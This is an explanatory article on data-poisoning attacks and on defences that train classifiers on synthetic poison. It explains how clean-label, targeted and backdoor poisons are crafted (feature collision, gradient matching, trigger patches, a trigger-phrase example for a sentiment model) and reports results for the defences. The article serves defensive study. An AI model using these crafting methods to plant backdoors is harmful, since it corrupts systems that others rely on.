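# Training on synthetic poisoned samples as a defence against clean-label and backdoor poisoning

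## What are clean-label and backdoor poisoning, and what does it mean to train on synthetic poison?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters part of a training set so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker needs no access to the computers that train the model, because training data often comes from web scraping, users or outside suppliers, and an attacker can contribute to any of these. In one family of defences, the defender builds poisoned samples, called synthetic poison, and trains on them. The attack that the defender copies to make these samples is called the surrogate attack. Depending on the method, the training produces a classifier that resists poison or a detector that recognises it.

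### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in what sets off the misbehaviour. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input, without modifying that input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to pass one specific bag as safe, and the system appears to work properly until that bag arrives. A backdoor is a learned link between an output and a trigger, which can be any pattern, word, phrase or style that the attacker can add to any input. The model behaves normally without the trigger. Both attacks leave ordinary test results almost unchanged, unlike cruder attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, which its owner can notice before deployment.

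*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides the standard image example of a backdoor. Its US street sign classifier identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On clean images, the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy. The backdoor persisted after the network was retrained on Swedish signs, and the retrained network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

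A text backdoor can work the same way. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred hostile film reviews to a sentiment classifier's training data, each containing the phrase "under a paper moon" and labelled positive. The classifier may then call any review with that phrase positive, even if the rest of the review is scathing.

The film-review example is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the sample and gives it the wrong label. A person who reads the data can catch this. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such poisons can be found with little effort in image data. They hid 100 dirty-label poisons among 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the 50,000 by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisons, all plainly mislabelled.

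In a clean-label attack, every altered sample keeps a label that a human checker would accept, so the attacker needs no influence over the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that leaving the images online for a data-collection bot to find can be enough. Backdoor attacks can be either clean-label or dirty-label, meaning that the poisoned samples are mislabelled. Targeted poisoning with wrong labels is trivial, because the attacker can insert the target itself with the wrong label and the model memorises it, so researchers study the clean-label version.

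### Quantities and measures

CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs usually used to test these attacks, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, so a rate of 1% means 500 images. In a common setting, the attacker can change each colour value of a poisoned image by at most 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, written ε = 16, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. In the attack of Geiping and colleagues, all 500 images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, so they make up a tenth of that class.

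Some papers report poison as a percentage of a single class, so their figures aren't directly comparable with percentages of the whole training set. When Turner and colleagues poison 6% of the target class, they alter 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. In attacks on language models, the absolute number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

Two measures recur throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of the model on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

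$$\text{CA} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\left[f_\theta(x) = y\right],$$

where $x$ is a test input, $y$ its true label, and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. In the version of Turner and colleagues it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x_i \text{ with } y_i \neq c \text{ and } f_\theta(T(x_i)) = c}{\text{number of test inputs } x_i \text{ with } y_i \neq c},$$

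where $T$ adds the trigger, $y_i$ is the true label of $x_i$, and $c$ is the label that the attacker wants. The condition $y_i \neq c$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class already. Abbasi and colleagues omit it, and on ten equally large classes a perfectly healthy model would then score about 10%.

A targeted poisoning attack tries to make the model misclassify a single input, so researchers repeat the whole experiment with many targets and report the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt normally counts as a success only if the model assigns the target to the class the attacker chose, rather than to some other wrong class.

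### Why poison with correct labels works

A clean-label attacker has to solve a nested problem. For targeted poisoning, Geiping and colleagues state it as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\left(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\right) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\left(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the target, $y^{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and $\Delta_i$ the small change to training image $x_i$, which is zero for every image the attacker does not control. $F$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from a given label. The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training, with correct labels $y_i$. The left-hand side is the attacker's objective, which depends on the parameters that training produces. To solve this exactly for a deep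 network, the attacker would have to trace the effect of every pixel through the entire training run. This is infeasible, so practical attacks use approximations.

Feature collision is the older of the two main shortcuts. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers in its second-to-last layer, and the final layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those lists, the feature space. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $\mathbf{b}$, say a frog, and a target $\mathbf{t}$, say an airplane, and compute the poison as

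$$\mathbf{p} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}}\ \|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{t})\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}\|_2^2 .$$

The function $f$ maps an image into feature space. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane in that space, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person sees a frog and labels it "frog". *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes how the poison frogs surround the airplane in feature space, so when training bends the boundary to put them on the frog side, the airplane ends up on that side too. The airplane is not in the training set, so the training loss does not penalise misclassifying it.

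The method is highly effective when the feature extractor is fixed. Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network, retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, and added a single poison image to the training data. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time, while average test accuracy dropped by 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that the set-up contributed to the perfect success rate, because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training images and could therefore fit any poison exactly.

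When training can change every layer, a single poison fails because the early layers adjust and move it back among the frog images. Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 poisons, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, to succeed about 60% of the time, and even then the network started from pretrained weights.

Gradient matching was the answer of Geiping and colleagues to models that train from scratch. At each training step the gradient of the loss indicates how the parameters should move. If the attacker could insert the mislabelled target, its gradient would steer the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker cannot insert it, but can choose small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss on the target with label $y^{\text{adv}}$, and $g_p$ for the summed gradient of the poisoned images with their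 true labels. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B} = 1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. With positive alignment and small enough steps, every update that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker computes all this on one clean pretrained model, so the alignment has to carry over to a victim with different starting weights. It did in the case they plotted: the alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network and was negative in a clean one.

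Gradient matching was far more effective than the other shortcut, feature collision, against a standard 18-layer network (ResNet-18) trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. At a 1% poison rate and ε = 16, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and the feature collision objective 1.25%. The experiment covered ten targets with eight new models each, so 1.25% is one success in 80. Feature collision worked about half the time in a shallow six-layer network with twice the pixel budget.

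Gradient matching also has weaknesses. Geiping and colleagues found that the poison succeeded in 91.25% of attempts when they accounted for the victim's random training crops and flips while crafting it, but in only 32.5% when they did not. On a benchmark with ε = 8, poison crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18 models and 8% of the time against a different architecture, VGG11. Crafting the poison on an ensemble of architectures raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

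In a clean-label backdoor attack, the model may not learn the trigger. If an attacker stamps a trigger on images of birds and leaves the label "bird", the model can classify them by their wings and beaks without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. They then made the images harder to classify, so that the trigger would be the easiest clue to the class. They either blended each image towards another class with a generative model or perturbed its pixels to maximise the loss of a separately trained classifier, then added the trigger and kept the true label. With the pixel perturbations, 75 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half the classes.

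Two further observations support this explanation. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. Heavy random noise weakened the attack, even though it also makes images hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that when an image has no strong features left, the model needs only a weak link to the trigger, and that this link is too weak to change the prediction when the trigger later appears on a clear picture of something else.

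Keeping the labels correct still tends to lower an attack's success rate. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 5.49% for BadNets restricted to correct labels and 65.69% for the attack of Turner and colleagues, at a poison rate of 5%, which is half of the target class. Dirty-label attacks come close to 100%. The gap is not inevitable, since *COMBAT* reached 97.73% with correct labels by training a network to generate the trigger.

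### Adversarial training

Training on synthetic poison descends from a defence against a different threat. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker perturbs slightly at test time, after training is over, so that a finished model misclassifies it. Adversarial training exposes the model to such inputs, with their correct labels, while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula, which for a training set of $N$ inputs reads:

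$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\left(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and dividing the sum by $N$ gives the average over the training set. (The original averages over the whole data distribution.) The perturbation $\delta_i$ must come from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the defender wants to withstand, for example all changes of at most 16 levels per colour value. As before, $F$ is the model, $\theta$ its parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The inner maximisation represents the attacker and finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation represents the defender and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those worst cases. In practice, the inner search uses projected gradient descent, which takes a few small steps that increase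 the loss and moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it falls outside.

Adversarial training has to be adapted to defend against poisoning. In adversarial training, the model might misclassify the perturbed input. With targeted poison, the model classifies the perturbed frog correctly but misclassifies an unaltered airplane. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that their poison frogs resemble adversarial examples with correct labels, and that the attack exploits how training on such examples affects the unaltered target. A defender who trains only on correctly labelled poison could therefore cause the misclassification the attacker wants. The defence also has to teach the model to classify the potential targets correctly.

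### Three uses of synthetic poison

Depending on the method, the defender gives the synthetic poison its true label, a harmless output that the defender chooses, or the label "poisoned".

Training on synthetic poison with correct labels aims to desensitise a classifier to poisoning. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) craft poison inside each training batch against the current model, then train on the poisoned images and the stand-in target images, all correctly labelled. The defender must control training, have enough compute for the extra work, and choose a surrogate attack and a limit, such as ε = 16, on how far the attacker may alter an image. The defender does not need to know the real target or trigger, or to have a set of images known to be clean. Geiping and colleagues consider it essential that the method works without a clean set,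 because after a breach of the data pipeline it may be impossible to tell which images are safe.

If the defender pairs the synthetic poison with a harmless output, it becomes a defensive trigger, which is the defender's own backdoor. Adding this trigger to an input may override the attacker's malicious response. Alternatively, the defender hopes that the model handles both backdoors in a similar way, so that removing the known one also removes the unknown one. Either version requires the defender to train the model or at least fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller dataset), and trusted samples make it easier to plant the trigger and check that it works. Both versions also rely on a guess about the attack, though less obviously, because the planted trigger has to resemble the attacker's closely enough inside the model to interfere with it.

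Samples labelled "poisoned" serve as positive examples for training a detector, a separate classifier that inspects data, inputs or whole models for signs of tampering. The detector also needs negative examples, which are data or models that the defender believes to be clean. The defender does not need to control how the suspect model was trained, which matters when the model comes from someone else. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how users lose control as they outsource more. A user who takes only a dataset from an outsider can still change every step of training. If an outside platform does the training, the user can only modify the finished model. If the model sits behind a remote interface, the user can do little more than screen or process its inputs.

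Of the three uses, detection depends most openly on a guess about the attack, because a detector learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. An attacker who knows that difference can remove it. For example, earlier work had found that neural detectors easily spot the fine-grained, high-frequency artefacts that many triggers leave in an image, so Huynh and colleagues designed their trigger to avoid such artefacts by restricting it to low frequencies and blurring the result slightly.

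## How can a classifier learn to resist poison that is crafted during its own training?

A defender can attack a classifier throughout its training and correct it after every attack. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that builds new synthetic poison in each training batch. They presented a first version at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2021. The attacks they defended against still work. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, reports that one of them, gradient matching, succeeded in 75–100% of trials against undefended models.

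### From the attacker's problem to the defender's objective

The attacker's nested problem has two levels, the choice of poison and the victim's training. A defender preparing for every such attack would also have to find a way of training that keeps the target correctly classified whatever changes the attacker chooses, which adds a third level. Nobody can solve this directly, because testing a single attack takes a complete training run and the defender doesn't know the target, the wrong label or which images the attacker altered.

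Geiping and colleagues fill these gaps with random choices from the defender's own data. Some images in each batch serve as surrogate targets, since the real target will usually be the same kind of image as the training data, such as another photograph of an airplane. The defender gives the surrogates a wrong label, which serves as the malicious label, and treats the rest of the batch as the images that the attacker controls. The defender then works out how the altered images would affect the model with its current parameters, instead of simulating a complete training run.

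In the notation of the previous section, the defender then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\in P}\mathcal{L}\left(F(x_i+\Delta_i^{*},\theta),\,y_i\right)+\sum_{j\in T}\mathcal{L}\left(F(x_j,\theta),\,y_j\right)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \Delta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{A}(\Delta,\theta).$$

$P$ is the part of the batch used as poison and $T$ is the part used as targets. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random batches, splits and malicious labels. $\mathcal{A}$ is the loss of the surrogate attack, which is low when the altered images in $P$ push the model towards the malicious label for the images in $T$. For gradient matching, $\mathcal{A}$ is the misalignment $\mathcal{B}$ between the two gradients. For Poison Frogs, it is mainly the distance between poison and target in feature space. The outer problem uses only true labels.

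This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker alters the images in $P$ to cause an error on the images in $T$, so the attacker and defender optimise different quantities. If $T$ is empty and $\mathcal{A}$ is the negative of the loss on the altered images, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

The objective relies on the unproven assumption that a model that resists a small attack at every training step will also resist poison that acts over the whole of training. This is plausible because, at each step, the model trains against a better-informed attacker than the one it will meet. A real attacker must fix the poison before training starts and guess the victim's parameters, whereas the defender's simulated attack uses the actual parameters. Experiments are needed to test whether this advantage is enough.

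### One training step

The algorithm repeats the following steps for every batch:

1. The defender puts each image in the poison part with probability $s$ and otherwise in the target part. On average, $s$ is therefore the mixing ratio, the share of the batch that becomes synthetic poison.
2. The defender chooses malicious labels for the images in the target part.
3. With the model's parameters held still, the defender runs a short attack. It alters the images in the poison part, within the limit ε, to push the model towards the malicious labels. The poison images keep their true labels throughout, as in a clean-label attack.
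4. The defender discards the malicious labels and gives the target images their true labels back.
5. The model takes one ordinary training step on the whole batch, with the poison images in their altered form.

The defender then discards the altered images and repeats the process with the next batch. An image may serve as a target in one pass through the data and as a poison in the next.

The training set may also contain real poison, which the defender can't recognise and treats like any other data. At a poison rate of 1%, a batch of 128 images contains one or two real poisons on average and, with $s = 0.75$, about 96 synthetic ones. Some of the real poisons end up in the poison part, where the defender adds changes on top of the attacker's.

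Gradient matching, as an attacker uses it, would be far too slow for this purpose. The attacker trains a separate clean model to stand in for the victim and refines the poison over 250 steps. An attacker does this once, but the defender would have to do it for every batch. Training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 40 passes, in batches of 128, takes 15,640 batches, or 3.9 million attack steps at 250 per batch. Each attack step also takes more computation than an ordinary training step, because it involves calculating how changes to the pixels would change a gradient.

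Geiping and colleagues made the attack practical to compute by using the model in its current state, which the defender already has, instead of a separate stand-in. They also cut the attack to 5 steps per update, for a total of 78,200 steps. Such a short attack can still be useful because the poison only has to work on one known set of parameters for one update, whereas an attacker's poison has to work on unknown parameters for thousands of updates.

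As a last change, the defender uses the most common label in the poison part of each batch as the malicious label. A real attacker's poisoned images all come from the intended wrong class, but a random batch contains only a few images from any given class. Choosing the most common label provides as many suitable images as the batch allows. Even with these shortcuts, training takes several times as long as usual.

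### A small batch with numbers

For example, with a batch of eight images and $s = 0.75$, the random split might put three frogs, a cat, a dog and a ship in the poison part, and an airplane and a truck in the target part. "Frog" is the most common label in the poison part, so it becomes the malicious label.

| Images | Part | Label during the attack | Image in the training step | Label in the training step |
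|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frogs, cat, dog, ship | Poison | True | Altered | True |
| Airplane, truck | Target | "Frog" | Unaltered | True |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a model with only two parameters, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. With both targets labelled "frog", the gradient of the loss is $g_t = (3, 4)$. Before the six poison images are changed, their summed gradient is $g_p = (4, -3)$. The dot product of the two gradients is $3\times4 + 4\times(-3) = 0$, so $\mathcal{B} = 1$, and training on these six images would not push the model towards classifying the airplane as a frog.

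The five attack steps change the six images by at most 16 levels per colour value and turn their gradient to $(5, 0)$. Now

$$\mathcal{B} = 1-\frac{3\times 5+4\times 0}{5\times 5} = 0.4 .$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on the six images alone would lower the attacker's loss by about $0.01\times15 = 0.15$, even though all six labels are correct.

The defender's training step also includes the airplane and the truck with their true labels. Suppose the model gives each of them a 20% probability of being a frog and an 80% probability of being its true class. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the true labels points the opposite way to $g_t$ and is a quarter as long, so it is $(-0.75, -1)$. The gradient of the whole batch is $(4.25, -1)$, and the attacker's loss falls by only $0.01\times(3\times4.25-4\times1) = 0.0875$, so the true labels cancel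 about two fifths of the poison's effect.

The correction grows as the poison takes effect. If the probability of "frog" reached 50%, $g_t$ would shrink to $(1.875, 2.5)$ and the gradient for the true labels would be its exact opposite. If the poison's own gradient were still $(5, 0)$, the whole batch would have the gradient $(3.125, -2.5)$. A training step would then raise the attacker's loss slightly, so the attack would progress no further. These numbers are invented, and a real network's gradients change at every step, but the example shows how the surrogate targets, with their true labels, counteract the poison.

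### Results against the same attack

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for each setting and covered three ways a victim might train a network. In training from scratch, the victim starts with random weights. In fine-tuning, the victim replaces the last layer of a pretrained network and then trains every layer. In transfer learning, the victim also replaces the last layer but trains only that layer.

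The results below are for the most favourable case, in which the defender imitates the very attack that the attacker uses.

| Attack | Success rate without the defence | Success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | 69.5% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 55.6% | 24.8% |

MetaPoison, an older attack than gradient matching, crafts poison on several partly trained models so that the poison works at different stages of the victim's training. Geiping and colleagues used existing MetaPoison datasets with a smaller limit on pixel changes, so the MetaPoison row isn't directly comparable with the others.

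The hidden-trigger attack is a clean-label backdoor. Its poisoned images resemble, in feature space, images that carry the attacker's patch, but the attacker uses the patch itself only at test time. The defence cut this attack's success by just over half, the smallest reduction in the table. One likely reason is that a defender imitating the attack has to guess a stand-in for the patch as well as for the target.

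If an attack succeeds in none of 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. Poison Frogs succeeded in three of 20, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 38%. The drops from 90% and 100% are far too large to be chance, but 20 trials are too few to show which of the targeted attacks the defence handles best.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed a rival defence and compared it with the method of Geiping and colleagues. They used 100 public versions of CIFAR-10 poisoned by gradient matching, with pixel changes limited to ε = 8, half the usual limit. The attack succeeded in 25% of cases without a defence and in none with synthetic poison at $s = 0.75$. No success in 100 cases puts the true rate below about 4%, a narrower range than the earlier results gave. For ε = 16,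 on 20 datasets, the paper lists the same fall from 90% to 0% as in the table above.

The protection reduced clean accuracy from 92.48% to 87.97% in the test on 100 datasets. Yang and colleagues report the same 87.97% for the test at ε = 16, which used different poisoned datasets, so one of the two figures may not be a separate measurement. The loss was greater on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. There the method stopped an attack that had succeeded on 40% of the datasets, but at $s = 0.5$ it reduced accuracy from 61.80% to 53.54%.

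Yang and colleagues also found that longer training helps the attacker. On the same 100 datasets, gradient matching succeeded in 25% of cases after 40 passes through the data and in 45% after the standard 200. They considered the method of Geiping and colleagues too slow to run for 200 passes, so the evidence for it comes from the shorter schedule, on which the attack is weaker.

### Why it works

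Geiping and colleagues attribute the protection to its effect on the feature space. In an undefended network, the poisoned images move next to the target, and the class boundary shifts to include both. In a defended network, the poisoned images stay closer to their own class and the target stays with its class, so the boundary doesn't need to shift.

If this is right, the protection should be present in the features before the network is trained on any real poison. Geiping and colleagues tested this by defending only the base model, the pretrained network from which the victim starts, and then training on poisoned data as usual. The poison succeeded in 20% of attempts, a lower rate than for any undefended attack in the table. Much of the resistance thus seems to come from features the network learned earlier, though not all of it can, since some attacks still succeeded.

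Yang and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion. They searched for the smallest group of poisons that makes an attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of the 500 gradient-matching poisons and failed without them. Yang and colleagues argue that an image can become an effective poison only if the loss changes sharply somewhere within the permitted pixel changes. Around most images, the loss is too smooth for the attacker to turn the gradient far enough. Training on altered images with correct labels should smooth the loss where it changes sharply, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

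About 90% of the poisons were effective in transfer learning, where the attacker has to match only the gradient of the last layer. That gradient has far fewer dimensions than the gradient of a whole network, which may be why last-layer attacks such as Poison Frogs are hard to eliminate. If the victim retrains only the last layer, the defence can't improve the features, so any protection in them has to come from the base model.

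A recent mathematical analysis deals with a simpler way of making a model less sensitive. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, lists the method of Geiping and colleagues among the defences that rest on experiments, and studies a penalty on the input gradient instead. The input gradient measures how much the loss changes when the pixels change. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\right]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\right\|^2,$$

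where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is closely related to adversarial training, because for small changes of length ε the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the input gradient.

Granziol proves, for a mathematical model of very wide networks, that the penalty weakens poison, but that the model always fits its training data less closely as $\kappa$ grows. Poison works through a few directions in which the model is unusually sensitive. The penalty reduces that sensitivity fastest, but it also removes some of the flexibility the model needs for ordinary images. In experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty lowered the attack success rate and always reduced test accuracy.

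This fits the accuracy loss that Yang and colleagues measured, but it doesn't prove that the method of Geiping and colleagues must lose as much accuracy. The theorems concern clusters of nearly identical dirty-label poisons, and the penalty involves no synthetic poison. A method that trains against particular attacks might lose less accuracy than a penalty on sensitivity in every direction.

### Poison generated once, in advance

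A defender can avoid most of the extra computation by generating synthetic poison once, before training. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) did this in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, where the poisoners are people who want privacy and the defender is a company that collects their photographs to train a facial recognition system. These people use tools such as Fawkes and LowKey to alter their photographs slightly before posting them online, so that a system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognise unaltered ones.

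Because the tools are public, the company can run them on its own images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues took more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities and ran the pictures of half the celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, without needing to know how the tools work inside. They fine-tuned a face recognition network to assign both the original and the altered pictures to the right person. They then discarded the last layer and used the rest of the network to match each new face with the most similar known face.

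Before this training, the network misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people who had altered all their online pictures 55–77% of the time, depending on the tool. Afterwards, its error rate for people who used the tools was no higher than for the average user. The result held on another collection of faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues repeated each experiment for 20 people, but with only one person using a tool at a time.

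The company also didn't have to give up accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined the robust network with MagFace, a more accurate system, and used the robust network only when MagFace had low confidence in a match. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered images were passed to the robust network. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered images and remained highly robust.

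Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial training, in which the attack changes with the model. A person who has posted an altered photograph can't alter it again after the face recognition company has copied it, so the company only has to resist a fixed set of changes. The poisoner of an ordinary training set must also finish the poison before training begins. The main difference is that the company has the exact tool that made the poison, while the defender in the work of Geiping and colleagues may know only the general type of attack.

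With that knowledge, generating poison in advance is enough. Without it, a fixed set of synthetic poison covers only the changes that worked on the model used to generate the set. An attacker could train a copy of the defended model and look for changes that work on the copy. Generating poison during training makes this harder, because the defender keeps searching for new weaknesses as the model changes. Even a public tool might be harder to imitate if it added secret randomness for each user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this possibility but leave the design of such a tool as an open problem.

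### An extension to wrong labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) later applied the idea to attackers who alter labels but not inputs, using a method called FLORAL. The attacker's aim also differs, since the attack is meant to lower accuracy in general and involves neither a single target nor a trigger.

FLORAL uses a support vector machine, a classifier that decides by a weighted vote of its training points:

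$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x,x_j)+b\right).$$

Here each label $y_j$ is +1 or −1, $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $\lambda_j$ determines how much training point $j$ shapes the boundary. The inner attack takes very little compute because it uses these weights. In every round, the defender ranks the points by weight and flips the labels of a random half of the highest-ranked ones. The defender then trains the classifier for one step on the altered data and uses the new weights in the next round.

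Unlike the method of Geiping and colleagues, FLORAL trains the classifier on synthetic poison with wrong labels. This prevents the classifier from depending too heavily on a few points. Flipping labels can also repair damage, because a mislabelled point often has a large weight, which makes it likely to be flipped, and with only two classes a flip restores its correct label. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL corrected 25–35% of the labels the attacker had changed.

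On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons with 20% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL finished training with 86.5% accuracy and an ordinary support vector machine with 77.1%. A neural network with standard adversarial training against pixel-style changes reached 85.3%. With 25% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL reached 76.8%, the support vector machine 71.7% and the neural network 65.5%. On clean data, FLORAL was about as accurate as the support vector machine.

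The benefit was much smaller on real text. Bal and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of the labels in a collection of film reviews and used FLORAL as the final layer of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. At the highest poison rate, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy and RoBERTa alone reached 77.2%. An ordinary support vector machine on top of RoBERTa reached 85.8%. The choice of classifier therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the synthetic poison for about 0.6 percentage points.

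Bal and colleagues attribute part of FLORAL's advantage to its poisoned labels changing every round, whereas the other methods train on a fixed dataset. Their main comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the only flipped labels in the other methods' training data were the attacker's, with no additional flips generated in advance by the defender.

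## Do ordinary augmentation and adversarial training achieve the same?

Crafting poison in every batch is slow, and the defender has to choose an attack to imitate. Adversarial training and data augmentation are more common techniques that also train a classifier on altered images. Data augmentation changes the images at random, usually to improve accuracy. Both techniques can stop some poisoning attacks, but each works mainly against changes that resemble its own. A defender who uses them doesn't have to craft poison, but still has to guess what kind of change the attacker will make.

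### Augmentation as simple synthetic poison

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the new sample is

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j .$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, an image of a frog and an image of an airplane become a frog with a faint airplane over it, and the label becomes 70% frog and 30% airplane. Cutout blanks out a random box in an image and leaves the label unchanged. CutMix fills the box with the same region of another image and splits the label between the two images' classes in proportion to area. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, $\lambda = 0.75$ gives a box of 16 by 16 pixels, so the second image contributes a quarter of the pixels and a quarter of the label.

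Geiping and colleagues argue that mixup, cutout and CutMix are special cases of their algorithm, each with a very simple surrogate attack. If the attack overlays a faint copy of the target on the poison image, as Shafahi and colleagues did to strengthen their poison frogs, the result is a mixup image. If it pastes a uniform grey patch at a random place, the result is cutout. If it pastes a patch from another image in the batch, the result is CutMix.

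The equivalence is complete for cutout, but for mixup and CutMix it covers only the images, because they blend the labels, while the algorithm keeps each altered image's own label. The defender also draws these changes at random instead of searching for the ones that would most harm the current model. This may not matter much for patches, since Geiping and colleagues found in their tests that patches cut from other images protected better than patches optimised to be the worst case.

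### How well augmentation protects

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) had already tested these techniques as defences in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They reasoned that a targeted attack bends the class boundary around a single image, putting it in a small pocket of the wrong class. Mixup trains the model to change its output gradually between one image and another, which leaves less room for such pockets.

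Borgnia and colleagues first tested a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on training images of one class and measured how often the network mistook patched images of another class for that class. With the patch on 10% of the class, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 57% of the time without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. With the patch on every image of the class, the rates were 100% without a defence or with mixup, and 36% with CutMix. Each figure is an average of only four runs. CutMix can cut the patch apart, but mixup leaves it whole in the blended image. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup fails because the network can still associate the whole patch with the class.

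They also report that CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% when the whole class carried the patch, but by only one percentage point when 10% of the class did. In the first case, the undefended network had probably learned to recognise the class by its patch, so it failed on unpatched test images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set.

For targeted poisoning, Borgnia and colleagues used gradient matching at a 1% poison rate with ε = 16. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker crafts the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation the victim uses. MaxUp, in the last row, makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Here the copies were four cutout versions.

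| Training | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
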